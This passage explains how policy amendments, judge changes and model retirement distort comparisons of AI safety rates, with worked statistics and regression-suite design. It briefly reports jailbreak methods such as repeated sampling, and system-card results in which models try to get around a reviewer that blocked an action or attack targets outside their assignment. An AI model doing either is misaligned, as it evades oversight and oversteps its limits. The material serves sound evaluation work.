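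Several results described earlier depend on models in this list. Palla and colleagues tested policy styles on GPT-4o-mini, which shuts down in January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reportedly used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1 to count abusive comments, and GPT-5.1 shuts down on April 1, 2027. After that, OpenAI's ordinary service will no longer offer either model for extending the count to later comments, though some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity.

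A forum that is about to amend its policy should therefore run the old judge on the new policy before the provider shuts that judge down. After the shutdown, the forum can't fill the missing cell of the crossed design.

Storing a judge with the provider doesn't protect it either. OpenAI plans to end its reusable prompt objects and evaluation grader tools on November 30, 2026, and advises customers to move their prompts into their own code. Fine-tuned models shut down when their base models do. OpenAI is also closing self-serve fine-tuning, and existing customers can't start new training jobs there after January 6, 2027. After that date, a platform with a fixed-policy classifier hosted at OpenAI can't retrain it there when the policy is amended.

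OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its free moderation endpoint, which scores content for each category of harm, and warns that policies built on those scores may need recalibration. The sample code in its guide uses the general name "omni-moderation-latest". OpenAI's *Moderations* reference also lists a dated version from September 2024, which is better for a forum that sets its own cutoffs. When OpenAI introduced this model in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, it also recalibrated the scores to reflect how likely content is to match a category. A forum that switched to it and kept an old cutoff of 0.8 would have applied a different standard without amending its policy.

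A model name that sounds fixed may not help much with pinning. For example, OpenAI's older text moderation model has one name ending in "latest" and another ending in "stable", but both point to the same deprecated snapshot.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* shows a better practice. Model Armor screens text for harmful content and for attempts to manipulate a model. Google numbers and dates its filter versions, describes what changed in each, and documents how customers can set the version. Version 3, dated July 20, 2026, upgraded the filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. Version 4 followed on September 18 with changes to reduce false positives. A customer who sees fewer flags in late September can check the version history for a possible cause.

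Other vendors let customers pin less. Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges* run on models that Databricks hosts. The one called Safety receives only the inputs and outputs of the system it checks, so a customer's policy amendment never reaches it. Another, Guidelines, accepts criteria in ordinary language. Even when a customer writes the whole prompt, the vendor may fix some settings. Zhang and Yang could not set the temperature for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so they had to use OpenAI's default.

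A judge's verdicts still vary between runs after a team has pinned everything it can. When Zhang and Yang scored 220 proposals twice with the same GPT-5.5 snapshot, 18 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed. At best, pinning keeps the distribution of verdicts the same, so the forum still has to measure how often individual verdicts differ.

Researchers will soon be unable to pin Perspective API, the most widely used toxicity judge in academic research, which Google's Jigsaw unit has offered since 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a position paper on what researchers should learn from the shutdown, comes with archived scores for 77 datasets and 5.9 million text snippets. Researchers can compare a new judge with Perspective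 on those snippets, but they can get Perspective scores for other text only until the shutdown.

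## Comparing safety rates graded under different policies

Once Perspective shuts down, researchers will have toxicity scores for old models and no way to score new ones on the same scale. AI developers create a similar problem each time they amend a policy, because their published violation rates are based on the old text and the next model's rate will be based on the new one. Finding out whether the newer model violates less requires grading both models' answers under the same policy.

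### Two models under two policies

Suppose a developer tests model 1 on 10,000 prompts, and its judge finds that 2.0 percent of the answers violate policy A. The developer then amends the policy to create policy B. A year later, model 2 answers the same prompts, and 3.0 percent of its answers violate policy B. On a chart of the two rates, violations appear to have risen by half.

The developer kept model 1's answers, so the judge can grade them again under policy B, which gives a violation rate of 3.6 percent. Model 2 therefore violates the current policy less often than model 1. The apparent rise of 1.0 point combines a 1.6-point rise from the new policy with a 0.6-point fall from the new model. With 10,000 prompts, a gap of 0.6 points is about 2.4 times its standard error. With 1,000 prompts, it could easily be due to chance.

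The developer can also grade model 2's answers under policy A. If the rate is 1.7 percent, model 2 does better under both policies, so the claim of progress holds whichever policy the reader prefers. If it is 2.4 percent, model 2 is worse under A and better under B. This could happen if policy B adds a ban on giving doses of prescription drugs, and model 2 avoids doses but insults people more often. Both rankings are valid, so the developer has to say which policy it is using.

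If an amendment changes the verdicts on at most a share d of each model's answers, each model's rate can move by at most d, and the gap between two models by at most 2d. The amendment therefore can't reverse their ranking if the original gap is larger than 2d. If the amendment only widens a ban, the two rates can't move in opposite directions, so a gap larger than d is enough.

Published gaps between models' safety rates are often small. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On requests about non-violent crime, the reasoning version of GPT-5 avoided unsafe output 99.5 percent of the time, and the older o3 model did so 98.5 percent of the time. A policy amendment could reverse that order by changing the verdict on slightly more than 0.5 percent of each model's answers, if the changes lowered GPT-5's rate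 and raised o3's.

### Toxicity scores that changed after publication

In the clearest case of regrading that changed published comparisons, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored text that other researchers had already scored with Perspective, using the then-current version (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). Jigsaw had retrained the service in the meantime, often without telling users.

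They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model and measure how toxic its continuations are. Under the original scores, from before September 2020, 21,744 prompts were toxic. When they rescored the prompts in February 2023, 11,676 were toxic, a fall of 46 percent (the paper's text gives 49). Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic.

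Many of the changes look like corrected mistakes. The toxicity score for the beginning of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. These examples suggest that the judge improved while the idea of toxicity stayed much the same, although Pozzobon and colleagues write of outdated definitions. A change in the judge and a change in the definition have the same effect on published figures.

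HELM, a Stanford benchmark that keeps adding models, scored each model when it joined and did not update the score. When researchers rescored the outputs of 37 models, less than six months after HELM's release, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. A Microsoft model dropped two places although its share stayed at 0.096.

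The scores changed little, and the least toxic models stayed at the top. The ranking moved so much because the models in the lower half had very similar scores. The old table could still be used to identify the best models, but not to choose between the 23rd and the 35th.

Many papers on reducing toxicity copied the scores of earlier methods instead of rescoring their outputs. One recent method, UDDIA, was published with a score of 33.2 percent for its worst-case outputs, alongside baselines that an older version of Perspective had scored. Rescoring UDDIA's outputs only months later gave 23.6 percent. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored every method, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had on publication, and an older method called DAPT looked better.

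Changing the judge also changes which prompts belong in each part of the test set. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, using the labels that came with the dataset. By 2023, nearly half of the prompts labeled toxic no longer counted as toxic, so that group had become much easier. Rescoring only the continuations made models look less toxic than rescoring both the prompts and the continuations. A developer that relaxes a policy has the same problem, because its set of "disallowed requests" now includes some that the policy allows, and regrading the answers doesn't remove them.

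### Attack success rates from different studies

An attack success rate is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two such rates can be compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack.

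"Comparison requires valid measurement" sets two conditions that together are enough for a fair comparison of two rates. The probabilities that the rates estimate must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own probability accurately (measurement validity). Amending a policy changes what counts as success, so it changes the probability being estimated. Two rates graded under different policies therefore fail the coherence condition, even if both judges make no mistakes.

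Studies can fail it without any amendment. One reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89 percent of requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B, against 31 percent for a rival, GCG. But Generation Exploitation took 392 answers to each request and counted a success if the best of them succeeded, while GCG got one answer. A request that works 1 percent of the time will work at least once in 392 attempts with probability

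1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98

To test the effect of repetition alone, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B 160 harmful requests, 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no jailbreak. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. An earlier study had reported 31 percent for a single attempt and 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, though most of the 17 scored below 60 percent on this model. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Llama 2 is old, and newer models may well resist repetition better, but repeated attempts raise the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from any model that sometimes gives them.

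The 160 requests were another problem. They were written for the earlier study to violate the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, with seven borderline and two clearly fine. These requests were poor tests from the start, but a good test set can develop the same flaw as soon as an amendment narrows a ban.

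Judges can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example from the paper, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge grades about 80 percent of each model's answers correctly, but its errors differ between the two. The published figures imply that it catches 76 percent of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless ones. For the second model, the figures are 90 percent and 30 percent. The measured rate of harmful answers is therefore 46 percent for the first model and 60 percent for the second.

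Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of answering safely, which two judges often mistook for harmful content. They rarely made this mistake with other models. The paper that reported this recommends publishing a judge's error rates separately for each model, which few jailbreaking studies do.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a developer knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the rate. Sensitivity is the share of violating answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The judge's flags include the violations it catches and the acceptable answers it wrongly flags:

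observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction used earlier for Pinterest's prevalence figures, in different notation:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90 percent flags 3 percent of a model's answers. If its specificity is 99 percent, the true rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.89, or 2.2 percent. If its specificity is 98 percent, the true rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.88, or 1.1 percent. The one-point drop in specificity roughly halves the result because nearly all the answers are acceptable, and the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of them instead of 1 percent.

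The gap between two models is much more stable. The table shows the correction for the two invented models under policy B, again with a sensitivity of 90 percent.

| Judge's specificity | Model 1 (3.6% flagged) | Model 2 (3.0% flagged) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.7 points |
| 98% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.7 points |
| 97% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7 points |

A developer that isn't sure of its judge's specificity should therefore trust the comparison between the models more than the individual rates, provided that the judge errs equally often on both models. If the judge's specificity is instead 98 percent on model 1's answers and 99 percent on model 2's, the true rates of unsafe answers are 1.8 and 2.2 percent, and model 1 is safer. The judge's specificity could differ in this way if model 1 explains its refusals at length and the judge mistakes some of the explanations for harmful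 advice.

Since a policy revision can change the judge's error rates, the developer has to measure them again under the new policy. If the judge keeps flagging content that the policy now permits, correcting the new safety rate with the old error rates makes the model look less safe than it is.

Measuring specificity precisely enough takes many labels. If people check 300 acceptable answers and find that the judge flagged 3, the best estimate of specificity is 99 percent, but the real value could plausibly be anywhere from about 97.1 to 99.8 percent. If that judge flags 3 percent of all answers, the true violation rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.1 percent, a range too wide to be useful. Checking 5,000 acceptable answers and finding 50 false flags would narrow the range for the violation rate to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent.

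### OpenAI's system cards

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, and OpenAI's cards from 2025 and 2026 show how often the test changes along with the model. In August 2025, OpenAI reported scores on two sets of disallowed requests. Recent models scored almost perfectly on the older set, so it no longer showed progress. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, consists of harder, longer conversations that resemble real use. Because the card included both sets, readers could see that lower scores on the new one came from harder prompts, but they could not convert an old score into a new one. OpenAI planned to stop publishing the old set.

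The same card shows how a policy's severity threshold can change the result of a comparison. In the category for sexual exploitation, the faster version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI's researchers read the answers and found that they violated the policy but were low in severity. The difference might have disappeared under a policy that banned only serious cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with its own, because policies, graders and datasets change. The card therefore lists updated scores for earlier models beside Astra's, so that readers can compare the models.

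Scores for earlier models come from their latest versions, so if GPT-5.6 Sol's score differs between two cards, the cause could be the policy, the grader, the test set or an update to Sol.

An update to the Astra card better isolates the effect of the test. On September 22, 2026, less than three weeks after publication, OpenAI added results from "slightly updated" versions of several alignment tests. On a test of how often a model tries to get around a reviewer that has just blocked its action, Sol's rate rose from 5 to 7.3 percent. On a test that tempts a model to attack a target outside its assignment, its rate rose from 55.4 to 59.6 percent.

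Comparing a score from the original test with one from the updated test could mislead readers. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, tried to get around the reviewer in 4.3 percent of cases on the updated test. That is close to Sol's original rate of 5 percent but clearly better than Sol's updated rate of 7.3 percent. OpenAI avoided the problem by publishing new scores for Astra and the comparison models and noting the change in the main text. Astra made no such attempts on either version, so it stayed ahead of Sol.

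The choice of prompts is harder to correct for. OpenAI built Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. A new model that fails just as often, but on different prompts, would therefore look safer on these benchmarks. The effect is probably strongest in a jailbreak test whose prompts come from attacker models told to break earlier GPT models. On high-risk biology, Sol refused 5.8 percent of these prompts and Astra 97.3 percent. No ordinary policy amendment could close a gap that large, but the gap is weak evidence of how much safer Astra is against attacks written for it. OpenAI says the earlier models' low scores were expected, and it drew half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training.

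### Compliance with a changing Model Spec

A change to a model specification affects the rules for every kind of answer. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reported that the company's models followed the specification significantly better than its best system from May 2024. OpenAI acknowledged that policy updates might explain part of the difference but believed most of it came from better alignment. It gave no breakdown.

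The first full set of figures came a year later in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which uses 596 prompts to test 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric for each prompt. It rates each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer counts as compliant if the median rating is 6 or 7.

| Model | Answers that comply |
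|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The same grader applies the same policy text to old and new models, which removes the worst problem with comparing figures across reports. The rise from 72 to 89 percent is still hard to interpret. Guo and Wolfe write that some increase is expected because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models, but that the results also reflect real improvement. They don't say how much of the rise each explains. GPT-4o may have scored higher than 72 percent under the rules in force when OpenAI trained it.

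Grading every model under the newest specification shows how well each meets the current standard. Measuring whether OpenAI has become better at making models follow its specifications would require grading each model under the one in force when OpenAI trained it. This is at least partly possible. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of October 27, 2025, remains available at a dated URL, so anyone with stored answers could grade them under both that version and the current one. They would also need to check the rubrics, since a rubric written for a new clause could contradict the old text.

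GPT-5 Thinking is both the grader and the model with the highest score. Other research has found that models tend to favour their own output, so some of GPT-5 Thinking's lead over the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking may come from grading itself. Grading the same answers with a judge from another company would be a simple check.

OpenAI amended the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026, so the March figures measure compliance with a version no longer in force. The release note describes the changes but gives no regraded scores for earlier models. GPT-4o's score could rise or fall under the new version, because the amendment narrowed some rules and widened others.

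Outsiders can run the tests themselves with OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* code. Its instructions warn that absolute scores may not be reproducible, though the direction of differences between models roughly should be. One reason is that the software skips some prompts for older models, which can't receive messages from developers in the required form. The default grader is "gpt-5", which doesn't specify a dated snapshot. Once the August 2025 snapshot shuts down, anyone who wants to extend the March figures will probably need a new grader and will have to regrade the old answers.

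### Bridging sets

A bridging set is a set of items graded under both the old and the new policy, or by both the old and the new judge, to link two series of figures. In the first example, the bridging set was model 1's 10,000 stored answers. Grading them under both policies showed that the amendment added 1.6 points to model 1's rate.

Grading one model's answers under both policies doesn't show how much the amendment adds to any other model's rate. Suppose the first model's rate rose from 2.0 percent under policy A to 3.6 percent under policy B, and an older model, model 0, scored 4.0 percent under policy A. Multiplying model 0's rate by 3.6 ÷ 2.0 gives 7.2 percent under policy B, and adding 1.6 points gives 5.6 percent. Both are guesses. If model 0 refused nearly every question about drug doses, its rate under policy B would still be about 4 percent. The set of answers graded under both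 policies should therefore include answers from every model in the comparison.

The regraded sample should also be large. If the developer regraded only 1,000 of model 1's answers, it would expect 36 violations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.5 to 5.0 percent. That interval includes model 2's 3.0 percent, so the developer couldn't tell which model had the lower violation rate. Since an AI judge can regrade all 10,000 answers cheaply, the developer has little reason to sample, except to choose answers for people to check.

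Without that human check, a missed amendment could reverse the ranking. If model 2 were worse than model 1 under policy A but better under policy B, a judge still applying policy A would wrongly rank model 2 below model 1, and the results would show no sign of the error.

Pozzobon and colleagues propose a smaller version for benchmarks that keep adding models. Each time a model joins, the maintainers rescore a fixed control set, and if its toxicity figures have changed, they rescore all the earlier models. This check is useful when someone else updates the judge without notice. A developer that has amended its own policy already knows that the standard has changed, so it can skip the check and regrade.

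Stored answers can't cover every kind of amendment. When the Model Spec gained rules about signs of delusions, old answers to questions about weapons or insults didn't show how a model would treat a deluded user. The developer has to write new prompts and run the old model on them too, which is possible only while that model is still available. It is worth testing older models on the new prompts and storing their answers before retiring them.

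### What a report should disclose

A reader who sees two violation rates for two models needs to know the following before comparing them:

- the date and text of the policy behind each rate, and the clauses that changed in between
- the version of each model, and whether the developer regraded its old answers, ran it again or copied a published figure
- how the developer chose the prompts, and whether it selected them because an earlier model had failed on them
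- how many attempts each prompt got, and whether one bad answer was enough to count as a failure
- the judge's exact version, with its sensitivity and specificity for each model under the current policy
- the rates under both policies for every model whose answers the developer regraded

Most of this information fits in a table and a paragraph. The error rates take the most resources to measure. A developer that can't measure them can still publish the raw answers that are safe to release, so that others can grade them.

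Some old safety rates can't be regraded because nobody kept the answers and the model no longer runs. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend marking such results as outdated or removing them from the current version of the benchmark. On a chart, the developer can end the old line at the date of the amendment, start a new one, and show the models it was able to regrade on both.

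## Regression suites and golden sets

Regrading stored answers shows what an amendment did after it took effect. A forum can learn much of this beforehand by running its judge on a regression suite, a fixed collection of test posts that it reruns whenever it changes the policy, the prompt or the judge model. Most of the posts come from a golden set, which experts have labelled under a stated version of the policy. An ordinary software test suite passes if nothing that worked before has broken, but after an amendment the team also has to check that the right verdicts changed.

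### A suite for one exemption

Starting March 1, the forum in this example exempts posts that quote a slur to report abuse directed at their author. It builds the suite in February.

The team first tags each post with the clause that decides it, so that it can pull out the posts an amendment might affect. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the open-source safety group ROOST, suggests having the judge return a rule ID such as "H2.f" with its verdict. Those IDs make a good first draft of the tags. Allowed posts break no clause, so each one needs a tag for the clause a careless judge would be most likely to misapply.

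The team then assembles the groups in the table. The sizes and pass marks are illustrative. The forum should set its pass marks before it sees any results.

| Group | Example | Old policy | New policy | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 clear violations | A user calls another user a slur | Violating | Violating | No verdict changes |
| 150 clearly allowed posts | A user writes that a man insulted her, without repeating the word | Allowed | Allowed | No verdict changes |
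| 60 required flips to "allowed" | She quotes the slur he shouted at her | Violating | Allowed | 57 of 60 correct |
| Required flips to "violating" | None, because an exemption bans nothing | Allowed | Violating | Does not apply here |
| 30 boundary pairs | He shouted the slur at her, or at her cousin | Violating for both | Allowed for her, violating for the cousin | Both verdicts correct in 27 pairs |
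| Three rewordings of the new clause, on all 420 posts | "Quoting a slur to report abuse aimed at oneself is not a violation" | Not run | Same as with the original wording | Flips at most 3 points above jitter |
| Identical repeats, on all 420 posts | The same post and the same text again | Same verdict each time | Same verdict each time | Jitter no higher than under the old policy |

The judge evaluates each post five times under each policy, and the team uses the majority verdict for the first five groups. Each rewording runs once per post, and the team compares its verdicts with those from a single repeat. The total is 5,460 verdicts, which is very little work for an AI judge.

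The clear cases should come from the whole policy, not just the rule on slurs, because fixing one rule can damage another. This happened with *aipsy-judge* (2026), a judge of how safely chatbots handle users' mental health. Its first version almost stopped reporting crises because the model dropped that field from the end of its output, and agreement with the reference labels fell from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.03. The second version raised it to 0.84 but became worse at rating advice, where agreement was 0.14 on a scale that also ends at 1, compared with 0.36 for the original model. A team that reran only the crisis cases would have missed this decline, which the third version mostly reversed by raising agreement on advice to 0.33.

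The experiment by Alloula and colleagues suggests that a judge could pass all 300 clear cases while ignoring the policy text. The required flips catch such a judge if they depend on the amendment, which the team can check by running them with the old text. If the judge already allows a post that quotes a slur under the old text, its "allowed" verdict in March will not show that it applied the exemption, and the team should replace the case.

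Adding an exemption should not change any verdict from allowed to violating, but the judge may still make this change. Given a clause about posts that report abuse, it might start to flag posts in which victims describe an insult without quoting it. The 150 allowed posts should include several such posts.

The boundary pairs test whether the judge applies each of the clause's three conditions, so the forum needs at least three kinds of pair. The first varies whether the abuse targets the author or her cousin, the second whether she quotes the man's slur or uses the same word about him, and the third whether she quotes it to report the abuse or to joke about it. OpenAI's guide includes such a pair in a sample policy on dangerous challenges for teenagers, which allows "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but not asking where to buy it "to try the challenge". *SafetyPairs*, by Helbling, Palaskar and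 colleagues, does the same with images, using an image generator to change only the detail that makes a picture unsafe, such as an insulting gesture.

The rewordings and repeats measure how much of the result is accidental. *Reliable to Expressive* (Lim, Choi and Kim) cites work in which stylistic changes alone changed safety judges' miss rate for violations by up to 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less swayed by superficial features of the text.

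The repeats should run on the same server settings as live posts. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* traced some flips to batching, in which a server processes several requests together. Standard software reproduced 22 of 55 suspected flips, and a setting that removes the effect of batching reproduced none. Closer review in the same study confirmed only 17 of 63 apparent flips, so someone should read the flipped posts before the team rewrites a clause because of them.

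### Golden labels that the amendment makes wrong

On March 1, the golden labels become wrong for the 60 required flips and for one post in each boundary pair. The forum should add new labels stamped with the new policy version and keep the old ones beside them, as in its archive. It should score the new policy only against the new labels.

Pinterest has the best-documented procedure. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a golden set in which every label refers to a fixed version of the policy. When the policy changes, experts relabel the existing set under the new guidelines before anyone changes the judges. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the "policy delta", the number of items that move from each old label to each new one. If a policy team meant to exempt a few dozen posts and sees 200 move, it can still rewrite the clause.

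The relabelling also tests the clause itself. Pinterest measures both how often its labellers agree and how often they are right. If labellers agree but are wrong, they have probably misunderstood the policy in the same way. If they often disagree, the policy may be ambiguous. For the forum, disagreement among experts on whether a quoted slur "reports" abuse is a reason to fix the wording before testing the judge on it. An Amazon Web Services product that turns written policies into formal rules separates the two problems in a similar way. Customers first test the rules, then run question-and-answer tests, which also show whether the system translates ordinary language correctly.

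Once the new labels exist, Pinterest scores its judges only against those. This can miss a regression, although Tian and colleagues argue that a judge that got worse on the rules that still apply would have a lower overall score. Suppose a golden set has 500 posts and the amendment changes the correct answer for 60. A judge still applying the old policy, with no other mistakes, scores 88 percent against the new labels. If the new text leads it to correct 50 of those 60 verdicts but get 20 of the unchanged posts wrong, its score rises to 94 percent. Pinterest already has both sets of labels, so it could score the changed and unchanged posts separately without any new labeling.

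The framework also lets a team set an exit criterion for a prompt. The paper's example is informedness 5 percent higher than a single non-expert reviewer's, where informedness is the share of violations caught minus the share of acceptable items wrongly flagged. None of the paper's eight combinations of model and prompt met this criterion on adult content. The best, GPT-5 with a balanced prompt, scored 3 points below the single reviewer, while a majority vote of three reviewers scored 6.8 points above. Pinterest combines several models in production, so these figures don't describe its live system, but they suggest that a criterion can look sensible and still be too high to meet.

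The forum's golden set will grow between amendments, so comparing scores on the full set would also be misleading. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a reporting template for high-stakes uses, gives the change since the previous version only for the dimensions that both versions measured. The forum can likewise compare February's score with March's using only the posts that were in the set both times.

### How many cases a pass requires

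If the judge gets all 60 required flips right, its true failure rate on such posts may still be about 5 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. When nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly

3 ÷ n

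for n above 30. The reason is that a judge with a failure rate of p passes n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives almost exactly 3 ÷ n. A judge that fails on 5 percent of such posts would pass all 60 about 4.6 percent of the time.

The suite has 300 clear cases because ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent takes 300 cases without a failure. The pass mark for the required flips, 57 out of 60, is weaker than it looks, because a judge with a true failure rate of about 12 percent could meet it. Most judges still could not. The best judge in the experiment that deleted a single rule made 82 percent of the required changes, equivalent to about 49 of 60.

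Much smaller suites are common. According to *A component that changes without a commit*, from the Bashmatica newsletter, Anthropic's January 2026 guide to testing agents describes 20 to 50 tasks from real failures as enough to start with. That is good advice for finding faults, since one failure shows that a fault exists, but a clean run of 20 cases is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

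The rule assumes that the cases are independent and randomly sampled from the posts in question. If a moderator writes six posts and a language model rewords each one ten times, the suite has 60 cases but provides little more information than six would. The boundary pairs are chosen to be harder than ordinary posts, so they are not a random sample, and their failure rate is a poor guide to how many users will get a wrong verdict.

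### Release, block or escalate

*SURE*, a protocol by Han, Jung and Lee in the workshop programme of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, is used to decide whether to release an update to a language model that answers the public. The old and new versions answer the same frozen set of safety prompts, and a judge labels both sets of answers. SURE requires the team to declare its "judge policy" in advance, meaning how the judge supplies the labels rather than the content policy it applies. An exact paired test then compares the labels, and the result is RELEASE, BLOCK or ESCALATE. A short audit card records the paired counts, the assumptions about the judge, how sensitive the decision is to the choice of test, and how the judge compares with people.

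The paired test uses only the prompts on which the two versions differ. Suppose 12 answers went from safe to unsafe and 3 from unsafe to safe. If the update made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With n changes in all and m in the smaller group, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 12 and 3 this gives 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) ÷ 32,768 = 0.035. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 3.5 percent of the time, so a gate with the usual 5 percent threshold blocks the update.

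Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test, and it tends to miss real changes. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios. At a nominal rate of 5 percent, the actual rate averaged 2 percent and never exceeded 3.7. In medicine this caution helps prevent false claims of an effect, but in a release gate it lets regressions through. If five answers get worse and none improve, p = 0.0625 and the update passes. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent in their scenarios. For 11 worse and 3 better, the exact test gives 0.057 and the mid-p version 0.035.

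In SURE's experiments, the choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of test. Alternative paired tests agreed with the exact one in 95 of 96 comparisons. Han, Jung and Lee applied the gate to 10 pairs of model versions with 12 judge policies each. It rejected in 56 of the 120 combinations, and the number of judge policies that blocked a given update ranged from 0 to 11. If every rejection was a block, at least six of the ten updates were blocked by some judge policies but not all, so the decision on most updates depended on the judge.

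Five annotators also labelled 300 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. Comparing their labels with the judges' showed that some judge policies were stable but uninformative. A judge that calls every answer safe is an extreme example, since it never finds a change or blocks anything. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) shows that a poor judge can be worse than none. In its experiments on mathematics problems, a judge whose scores were slightly negatively correlated with the true results did worse as a gate than accepting or rejecting changes at random.

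Even a good judge may treat the two versions differently. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had fixed judges compare 20 pairs of coding agents whose work could also be checked by running tests. In 32 of 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judge's errors detectably distorted the comparison. In eight cases the judge's verdicts indicated an upgrade that the tests could not confirm.

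The same design works for a policy amendment, with two changes. Experts have to supply the labels, because the judge is now being tested, and each verdict is scored against the policy version that produced it. A post has "worsened" if the judge was right under the old policy and is wrong under the new one. The forum would run the paired test on golden posts whose correct answer did not change, perhaps a few thousand, and compare one verdict per post under each policy. Jitter then adds noise but does not bias the test, because random flips are equally likely in both directions when the two runs are alike.

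The paired test alone would approve a judge that ignored the amendment. Its verdicts on unchanged posts would stay the same apart from jitter, and the result would be RELEASE. The required flips and the boundary pairs therefore need their own pass marks. For the forum, a workable rule would be:

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| RELEASE | Every group meets its pass mark and the paired test finds no significant worsening |
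| BLOCK | A clear case changes, the paired test finds worsening, or fewer than 50 of the 60 required flips are correct |
| ESCALATE | Anything in between, or experts disagree about the labels |

Escalation might mean that the exemption takes effect on time but people review every post that depends on it. The team should consider the size of the change as well as the p-value, because the test ignores posts whose results stayed the same. If 12 posts get worse results and 3 get better ones, the net loss is 3 percentage points on 300 posts but only 0.09 on 10,000.

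Some evidence suggests that item-by-item gates work better than gates that compare totals. *SAGE* (2026) tested them on agents that revise their own instructions and keep a revision only if it passes a gate. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, replacing the original gate with an item-by-item comparison raised the final score by 6.2 points on average, and adding a statistical test raised it by another 2.5.

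### From the suite to live posts

A suite of a few hundred posts can't represent everything users write, so several organisations add a trial on real content. OpenAI's guide recommends running a revised policy through gpt-oss-safeguard before rollout to see how it would label content, which can reveal overly broad definitions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes replaying past conversations, with identifying details removed, through a model before its release, because fixed evaluations are too narrow to show how often it will misbehave in use. The forum could replay last week's posts under the revised policy and have moderators read those whose verdicts changed.

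The guide also suggests testing alternative definitions against each other "directly in production". This is convenient, but two users could then post the same sentence on the same day and get different verdicts. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends staged rollouts, either as a shadow run or to a small share of traffic, with rollback criteria set in advance. In a shadow run, the judge applies both policies to every post but the forum acts only on the old policy's verdicts, which allows the same comparison without treating users unequally.

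Pinterest's rule for its prevalence figures is stricter than anything in OpenAI's guide. An expert must review every change to a prompt or policy, and the change must meet thresholds on the golden set. Dobi and colleagues say this adds overhead but prevents "silent metric shifts". A later version of their paper, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, adds that the team tunes prompts mainly to reduce false flags.

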